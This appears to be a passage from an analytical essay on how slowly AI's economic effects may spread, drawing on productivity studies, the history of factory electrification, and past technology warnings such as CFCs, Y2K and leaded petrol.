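Products lag behind methods partly because being able to do something is different from doing it reliably. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. It will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires getting each step right 99.9% of the time. Developers can easily spend longer fixing the rare failures than building the first working version.

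In medicine and other dangerous fields, people also have to check a product before they rely on it, and for good reason. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn them of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. When Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

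Another limit is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down. A model can't learn it from the internet, so developers have to put a product into use and see what goes wrong. But customers are reluctant to use an unreliable product. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor Waymo first offered driverless rides to the general public in 2020.

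Adaptation is often the slowest stage because nobody can do it alone. A doctor can learn to use an AI system in a few weeks, but can't change who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier technologies had already made quick. Word processors and databases made it easy for lawyers to draft and search documents. AI makes both tasks easier still, but doesn't shorten the client's wait for a court date.

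Speeding up a short stage of a long process saves little time overall. If an invention takes 2 years to develop and another 18 to spread, developing it instantly would cut the time to its full effects only from 20 years to 18. So the argument depends on whether AI can also speed up the spread.

### How electricity changed factories

The best-known example comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were then puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. David replied that someone in 1900 could have been just as disappointed with electricity. The light bulb was two decades old, but only 3% of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, as *The Dynamo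 the Computer and ChatGPT* recounts.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts beneath the ceilings. Belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines. Owners stacked the factory on several floors around the engine, according to the History News Network, and had to arrange the work to suit the belts.

Many of the first factory owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained little, because power was usually only a few per cent of a factory's costs. Other owners used several motors, each driving a group of machines through a shorter shaft. The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a single-storey building with roof windows and overhead cranes, and a worker could stop one machine without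 stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same labour and equipment.

Beger gives figures for the delay in *The Installation Trap*. Electric motors supplied 5% of factory power in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Over the first 20 years, growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) hardly changed. Productivity then grew by 5.3% a year in the 1920s, enough to produce two-thirds more from the same inputs by the end of the decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new way of running factories that the motor made possible. Most of the benefit therefore arrived about 40 years after Edison's first power station, when more than half of factory power was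 already electric.

This is good evidence that people can adopt a technology widely and still get little from it for years, but the 40-year figure is much less useful as a forecast for AI. Factory owners waited partly because their old buildings and engines still worked. A company can replace its software much faster, but AI users mostly have to change job descriptions, contracts, habits and regulations, and nobody knows how long that will take.

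### Having access and using it

By some measures, people have taken up AI faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of working-age Americans were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer took three years to reach a similar share.

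A computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that "deployment is not diffusion", and that what matters is how long people use AI and what they use it for. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, but had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

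Narayanan makes the same point about work in general in his slides. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive during those hours, total labour productivity rises by about 0.1–0.9%. A gain of 5% would require people to use AI for a fifth of all working hours.

Those figures date from 2024. Two years later, economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of American executives, similarly describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured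 gains were smaller than they perceived.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how quickly light use can become heavier. For almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried them on any given day. Having to select these models manually was a real barrier. In 2025 OpenAI removed it by making ChatGPT switch to them automatically. Users had nothing new to learn, and use rose dramatically.

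### What happened to programmers

Software is the best place to test the argument because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. By the end of 2024, they were writing about a third of new functions in the United States with AI's help, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. They matched each programmer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They also applied the same method to programming tools without AI, to check that it did not find gains where there should be none.

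With all generations of AI tools combined, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects that programmers worked on by 50%, and releases (finished versions for other people to use) by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common in four large app marketplaces, but total use of newly launched apps had not increased in any of them. The data can't show whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

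Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. Somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for that. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. An elasticity of 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all. Let X be the amount of code reaching a stage and H the human effort available there, both starting at 1. If the two count equally, which is a simplification, the stage produces

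((X^(−3) + H^(−3)) / 2)^(−1/3).

Doubling only the amount of code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. After the first doubling, writing code faster adds very little until people or other AI systems can review it faster too.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave them a year to do so, with no limit on how much AI they could use. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that colleagues accepted. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not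 changed in the same months to remove trends that affected everyone.

The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, but the company's total output didn't come close to doubling until the tenth month. The gains were largest in newer collections of code and almost absent in the oldest ones, a pattern similar to that of the factories with shafts and belts. Output here means accepted changes, which is also very different from the value of what the company sold.

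Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or the problems may take longer to appear.

The two teams disagree about how much a better model helps by itself. Demirer and colleagues found that gains rose around major model launches. The study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain after three launches, though the company's records did not show which model each developer was using.

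Both results are consistent with effects lagging behind capabilities, but neither supports a delay of decades. Ten months is a short time for a doubling, even at a company that He and colleagues regard as unusually favourable to AI. If other professions could change as quickly once their managers wanted them to, the delay would depend mostly on how long managers took to want the change.

### Productivity and data centres

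American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. AI is probably not the main cause. The acceleration began before companies had invested much in AI, when Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. Carollo and colleagues also think its causes are mostly earlier. AI may have started to contribute since then.

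Labour productivity can also rise because each worker has more equipment or because firms use their existing equipment harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares labour productivity with total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity grew by about 2.5% and the adjusted measure by 0.07%. Economists often revise the adjusted figure, so one year's result is weak evidence, but it shows no obvious sign of an AI boom.

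AI's effect on spending is much easier to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman, an economist who once advised President Obama, puts investment in data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of American GDP. He entered the amount above the earlier trend into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. This extra investment had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of it went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American production, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%.

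Furman's estimate covers the effects of building data centres and deliberately excludes any gains from using them. Furman sees signs of higher productivity from using AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

Small early gains are weak evidence about later ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve" in 2021. When firms reorganise around a new technology, their staff spend time on new procedures and training, which statisticians mostly do not count as output. Measured productivity can therefore look disappointing while firms are doing the work that will raise it, but it would look equally disappointing if the technology were no good.

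### Reasons the lag could be shorter

Electricity companies had to run wires to every customer, whereas AI reaches people over the internet, on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this removes one slow step, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. In their view, diffusion feels much faster because people now have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it.

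Lags may have been getting shorter. The IMF (2025) explains that steam did little for overall productivity at first because steam-powered industries were a small part of the economy, and the gains from computing came sooner. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. That lag is shorter than electricity's 40 years, but two technologies are too few to establish a trend.

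AI can also help with its own adoption, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory. An AI agent can rewrite an old database, train staff to use the new one and draft a letter to the regulator. The company that He and colleagues studied had AI review much of the extra code that AI had written. It needed no outside permission to do this, but a hospital that wanted AI to approve prescriptions would need permission from regulators and probably from its insurers. The hospital might not get that permission even if AI improved its letters to them.

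AI would bring a bigger change if it replaced whole workers instead of single tasks. Companies already arrange their work around people, so they might need to reorganise very little to use a system that could do everything a remote employee does. In the formula for a stage of production, such a system would increase H as well as X, and multiplying both by ten would multiply output by ten. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes a similar objection to Narayanan's comparison with the internet, because the internet never took over large parts of people's occupations in the way Narayanan expects AI to. New companies could also use AI for most jobs from the start and take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

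This is probably the best reason to doubt that AI's economic effects will take decades. But it requires systems that can handle open-ended work without supervision, which the CRUX agents could not do in summer 2026. Even an excellent new employee needs months to learn how a firm works, partly because much of that knowledge is tacit.

Some effects, such as cyberattacks, don't depend on wide adoption. Recursive self-improvement requires only a few companies to change how they work, and those companies are the keenest adopters. Anthropic, for example, has been quick to hand research over to Claude. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't hold back this sort of progress, although shortages of chips and electricity might.

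The argument from slow diffusion therefore applies only to the speed of AI's effects, which is one of the five things people may mean by "fundamentally different", and only to effects that require many people to change their habits. The effects could still be enormous in the end. Carollo and colleagues find little effect on productivity so far but think large and lasting effects are likely. The range of work AI can replace, and whether it acts without human direction, depend mainly on the systems themselves. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice mistakes and write rules, but it would not help with an irreversible mistake made by a system still in the laboratory.

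### The position in November 2026

On 10 November Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology", and expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They think institutions are a source of stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform.

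Kapoor and colleagues distinguish their view from two others. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues are surprised that some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down, expect the same. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this second attitude can also do harm, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

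Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Optimists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials but want to know how to shorten them, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the agencies that approve drugs.

This makes the position more useful but also harder to test. If people can remove bottlenecks, the length of the delay is partly a choice. If AI transforms medicine by 2032, the delays may never have been as important as Kapoor and colleagues thought, or governments may have taken their advice.

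Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI's effects will take decades is testable, although they have said that many readers find the core of their view almost tautological. American labour productivity grew by a little under 3% a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War. If it grew by 5% a year for several years around 2030, while firms and laws stayed much as they are, that would count heavily against the forecast. The forecast would also be weakened if heavily regulated fields changed as fast as programming, if companies staffed mostly by AI began to displace established ones, or if output jumped after each new model without a period of learning. None of this had clearly happened by late 2026, although Demirer and colleagues' finding about model launches is slight evidence of the last.

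Productivity statistics can't test their separate claim that AI's risks arise only when people deploy it. Serious harm from an unreleased system would be evidence against that claim, and the attack on Hugging Face is already weak evidence against it.

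## What happened after past warnings about technology

People who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies often add that earlier generations feared those technologies too, and that the disasters never came. Trump's comparison of AI with climate change was a crude version of this argument. Testing it against past warnings is hard, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it and prevented the disaster.

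### Four outcomes of a warning

A warning is a false alarm if the harm would not have occurred even if everyone had ignored it. If the danger was real and people acted in time to prevent it, the harm was averted. Sometimes the harm comes despite the warning, because people ignored it or did too little too late. Some warnings remain unresolved, because the evidence is thin or experts still disagree.

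False alarms and averted harms look the same afterwards. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse, the city strengthens it, and it stands. Beforehand, you gave the engineer a 50% chance of being right. The repairs had an 80% chance of saving the bridge if the engineer was right, and it would have stood anyway if not. Seeing it stand should lower your estimate that the engineer was right only from 50% to 44%. If the city had done nothing, the bridge's survival would be strong evidence that the engineer was wrong.

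When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that is good evidence of a false alarm only if nobody did much to prevent it. Otherwise, judging the warning requires evidence of what would have happened without the precautions. If workers repaired a bridge after a warning, for example, that evidence could be what happened to a similar bridge that nobody repaired, or deep cracks they found when they opened up the deck.

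### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The closest thing to a count comes from health and environmental regulation. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner looked for cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting on an imaginary danger. They found 88 and published their verdicts on them in 2007. Many of the accusations came from critics of regulation, and more than a quarter appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health.

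In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner identified four "regulatory false positives". To count as one, regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67%.

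| Verdict | Cases | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | 13% | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

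The American response to swine flu was the costliest of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. In experts' experience, a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested storing the vaccine until the disease spread, but others thought distributing it would then take too long. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, officials suspended the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease.

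The other three did less damage. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, carried a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that most scientists now think doesn't apply to people. American regulators stopped approving food irradiation in the late 1960s, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They resumed in the 1980s, once larger reviews had found it safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest again. The fungus returned but did far less harm, probably because the weather was different.

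Hansen and Tickner argue that officials in most of these cases could not have known better at the time. That seems fair, and it means a false alarm can be reasonable. Two of the four false positives, swine flu and corn blight, are diseases, so only two concern a technology.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria Hansen and colleagues used label highly uncertain risks as real. For example, Cox said the researchers treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. Criteria like these could lead a researcher to miss false alarms.

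Cox is right that some of the 28 "real risks" are doubtful. They include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe in ordinary amounts. But his objection mostly moves cases from "real" to "uncertain" rather than to "false". If half of the 28 moved, the remaining 14 would still outnumber the four false alarms. A more serious problem is that the large uncertain group probably contains false alarms that nobody could yet prove. Mobile phones now look like one, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization (WHO) found no link with brain cancer. Other uncertain cases now look more like real risks. The WHO's cancer agency classifies polybrominated biphenyls, a group of flame retardants, as probably causing cancer.

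The definition also excludes alarms that regulators ignored, since they can't have overreacted to them, so the count doesn't show whether warnings are usually right. For example, it leaves out the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which is about as clear a false alarm as there is. Adding all 11 alarms that regulators ignored would raise the total from 4 to 15, but that is too many, because one of them was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure thousands of women.

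Neither figure is a base rate for warnings in general, because the sample consists of warnings that somebody had called false and so leaves out most of those that everybody accepts. Most of the cases concern particular hazards such as food additives, pesticides and medicines. Only a few, including nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, concern a whole technology. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced", but their evidence better supports the narrower claim that people who accuse regulators of overreacting can seldom prove it.

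### Radio, comics and screens

Fears about new media make a better case for the sceptics. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Researchers have since raised nearly the same questions about comics, television, video games and social media.

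Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle into four stages. It starts when a new medium takes up more of children's time and adults connect it with something that already worries them, such as youth crime. Politicians then take up the cause, which easily wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect children, so they start from scratch. They first ask whether the medium harms children in general, and only slowly move on to asking which content affects which children. Before they have finished, a newer medium arrives and the cycle begins again.

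In a 1954 book, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to many children's "maladjustments". The book helped bring in restrictions on what comics could contain. Youth violence remained a problem, and people later blamed it on television and video games.

Part of the alarm seems to come from unfamiliarity. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. Adults who judge a new medium usually have the least experience of it.

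According to Orben, evidence did not settle the earlier worries, so they can't all be counted as false alarms. People stopped asking about radio because they had started asking about television. The strongest claims were almost certainly wrong, since the children of 1941 grew up without any obvious damage from radio dramas. Whether there were smaller effects on some children is mostly unresolved, and researchers are still arguing about social media.

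The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, argues that many warnings people now laugh at came true by the standards of those who gave them. Books did make people worse at memorising long poems, for example, and coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise. The point is useful, but few people today would call either outcome a disaster. Anyone judging an old warning has to decide whose values to use, and the values of people who grew up with the technology usually prevail.

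### Machines and work

Warnings that machines would put people out of work go back at least 250 years. In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills, because they would exclude thousands of people from useful work. David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of the time, originally thought that machinery benefited everybody, but in 1821 he wrote that he had changed his mind and that it could make part of the population "redundant".

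*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) argues that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were mostly wrong. The machines of the early nineteenth century could do only a limited number of things, and they increased the demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new products and, with them, new industries. Economists of the time did not foresee that a displaced weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators.

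Later forecasts were also wrong. In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader's prediction that within thirty years the world might need as little as 2% of its labour force to produce everything people demanded. When the thirty years ended in 2025, the world still needed far more than 2%.

But workers who feared for their own trades were often right. After 1815, factories rapidly wiped out the trades of Britain's handloom weavers and frame knitters. Factory wages rose, but the incomes of most people who worked at home fell. Mokyr and colleagues describe this as "by and large a one-generation affair", but a generation was most of a weaver's working life. Workers in general also gained slowly. On one estimate, British real wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30% higher than in the 1780s, a rise of under 0.4% a year. By many estimates, wages took longer than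 an average working lifetime to reflect the growth in productivity.

The Luddites, whose name now stands for a mistaken fear of technology, broke machines for different reasons in different places. In Nottingham they were angrier about low pay and working practices than about the machines themselves, while the wool-croppers of Yorkshire wanted to slow mechanisation.

So people who feared machinery were wrong about permanent mass unemployment but right that some workers would face decades of hardship. Anyone counting past warnings would have to count these as two predictions. The pessimists would also have seemed much more accurate in 1840, when the weavers were ruined and most wages had changed little, than in 1900.

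### Four warnings compared

The warnings about CFCs, recombinant DNA, the Y2K bug and leaded petrol were more specific than most fears about media. In each case somebody described how the technology would do harm, so both the mechanism and the response can be checked.

| Technology | Who warned | Evidence at the time | What people did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | Two chemists, 1974 | Laboratory chemistry and a calculation | Some bans from the late 1970s, a treaty in 1987 | An ozone hole, now slowly recovering |
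| Recombinant DNA | The researchers themselves, 1974 | Plausible reasoning, no accidents | A short pause, then safety rules | No known outbreak |
| Two-digit years (Y2K) | Programmers, from the 1970s | A fault that anyone could reproduce | Very expensive repairs in the 1990s | Scattered minor failures |
| Leaded petrol | Health scientists, 1920s | Deaths among workers, and lead's history as a poison | Little until the 1970s | Lasting harm to millions of children |

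Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability would let them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then attack ozone, the gas that shields life from most of that light:

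Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss when the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. Manufacturers disputed the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, and other uses of the chemicals continued. The US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984, so a reasonable person might then have thought the danger exaggerated. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. The forecasts had left out icy clouds in the polar stratosphere, which greatly speed up the destruction. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* points out that the discovery came from research with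 another purpose, and calls this hardly reassuring about deliberate monitoring.

Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, and later to end almost all of it. Chlorine in the stratosphere has since declined, and a United Nations assessment expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world that had kept producing more CFCs each year, and it lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Evidence of averted harm is rarely this strong. The ozone hole showed that the danger was real before the treaty could reduce it, and later measurements showed that the treaty was working. Even so, critics of regulation listed ozone depletion as a false alarm in 1994, which is why it is among Hansen's 88 cases.

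The warning about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, came from the people developing the technique. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and in some cases to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The American government issued rules along these lines in 1976.

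A commentary in Fortune (2024) treats Asilomar as proof that scientists can set effective guardrails for their own inventions. They did set some, but the evidence suggests that the original experiments were much less dangerous than people had feared. Researchers later put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, under strict containment, and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. They also learned that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. The government began to relax its rules in 1979. For those experiments Asilomar was probably a false alarm, but the delay did little harm and was sensible because it gave scientists time to run the tests. This is not evidence about the danger of organisms that somebody alters to be more harmful, or that become so by accident, like the Australian mousepox virus.

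The Y2K bug arose because programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations started work on it only in the 1990s. They had unusually good evidence, because they could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs start at around $300 billion.

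Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States lost some of its satellite intelligence for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome, the kind of harm the repairs were meant to prevent.

Countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on Y2K repairs and also had few problems. This suggests that the predictions of failing power grids were wrong and that some of the spending was wasted. But the comparison is imperfect, because those countries generally depended less on old, custom-built software and also benefited from the corrections that American suppliers had made to programs sold worldwide. Firms that set their clocks forward as a test and saw their billing systems fail clearly avoided real breakdowns by fixing them. The warnings that society would collapse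 were probably a false alarm, but the repairs probably prevented many expensive failures.

People had good reason to worry about leaded petrol from the start. In 1921 General Motors researchers found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee examined about 250 people over several months, found no grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades.

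A few months was far too short to detect slow poisoning. The European Environment Agency describes the same mistake in Britain's handling of mad cow disease, where officials treated "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm" although nobody was looking for the evidence. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had encountered lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, estimated that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. By 1990 the average lead level in young American children's blood had fallen by about three-quarters. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Algeria, the last country to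 sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Stronger evidence did not reliably bring faster action. Lead had already killed people when scientists warned about it, yet serious restrictions took almost fifty years. The warning about CFCs rested on a calculation, but the first bans came within about four years. It probably helped that spray cans had cheap substitutes, and that nobody could blame ordinary causes for the ozone hole over Antarctica, whereas the loss of a few IQ points in a child was hard to notice. In the Agency's case studies, decades often passed between a credible warning and effective action, and sometimes more than a century.

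### The missing dataset

These cases show that all four outcomes happen, but not how often. Estimating that would require a systematic dataset of warnings that a technology would cause a catastrophe, with a record of what followed. People on both sides of the argument about AI would find it useful, and some have asked for one, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published one.

The existing collections of past warnings mostly contain cases chosen by outcome. Pessimists Archive gathers old news clippings about the dangers of inventions that people now value, such as electricity, bicycles and lifts. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's studies, published in 2001, contains only cases in which early warnings proved right and nobody acted on them in time. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.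 A person could produce almost any share of false alarms by varying how many cases they took from each collection.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had worked on a severe and unfamiliar problem at least ten years ahead, with little feedback on whether their efforts were working. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, and each case received a score out of 10. None matched the physicist Leo Szilard, who, as AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* recounts, patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and had the British government keep the patent secret. Y2K scored 5.8 and Asilomar 5.7. Patterson got only 3.7, because he was responding to a problem that already existed. The scores are rough and subjective, and they measure foresight, not whether the warning was correct. The survey also found that even people who seemed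 to have no chance to practise usually got some feedback.

The best model for a proper dataset of past warnings is an older one. Edward Lawless and colleagues identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and chose 45 for detailed study. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur later judged 31 of these controversies, from 1948 to 1971, with about thirty years of hindsight. Lawless chose the cases without strict criteria, but before anyone knew how most of them would end. Mazur found that warnings from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners.

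Somebody could repeat this for later decades and for larger dangers. They would need to pick the warnings from newspapers, journals and official hearings of the time, and record who gave each one, whether that person had helped build the technology, how likely and how large they said the harm would be, and what people then did. Most of this is ordinary archival work, but judging which harms people averted would be much harder because it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Newman and colleagues could estimate this for the ozone layer because they understood the chemistry, but nobody has a comparably good estimate for Y2K.

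## What past warnings can and cannot tell us about AI

Without a proper count of past warnings, people argue from the ones they happen to remember, as many did after Coxon's resignation. Marie Boran's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) recalled 1940s newspaper warnings that electronic computers would turn people into "degenerate serfs", and predicted that in 30 years somebody would write a column about the great AI panic of the 2020s. Pitcher's *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive. Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (November 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called history "a helpful guide" and its lesson reassuring.

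### From a list of panics to a base rate

Grady and Castro build a theory from such memories in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Their "tech panic cycle" closely resembles Orben's, but in theirs newspapers and threatened industries help spread the fear, which fades once the public gets used to the technology. Novels, recorded music and films all went through this cycle. Grady and Castro advise governments to hold off on laws aimed at generative AI until the panic has passed.

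This advice is flawed because fear can fade while the danger remains. Public concern about leaded petrol died down after the 1920s, but it kept poisoning children for another half-century. One of the think tank's own cases is also ambiguous. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records because it thought records would destroy their jobs. Live music survived, but the union lifted the ban only in return for royalties, so the alarm changed how the industry paid musicians. Grady and Castro concede that society and markets often adapted to real risks.

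A better version of the argument uses a base rate, meaning how often something happened in similar past cases. The reasoning is that most warnings that a new technology would do enormous harm were false, so the warning about AI, as another of these, is probably false too unless something sets it apart. This is a respectable way to begin a forecast, because it allows for exceptions and puts the burden of proof on whoever says that this warning is one.

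In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) discusses past predictions of catastrophe in general. After the First World War many people, including the British prime minister, expected chemical weapons to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Neither happened. But Mueller also quotes with approval a newspaper editorial which argued that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If restraint prevented some of these disasters, that is a reason to restrain AI as well.

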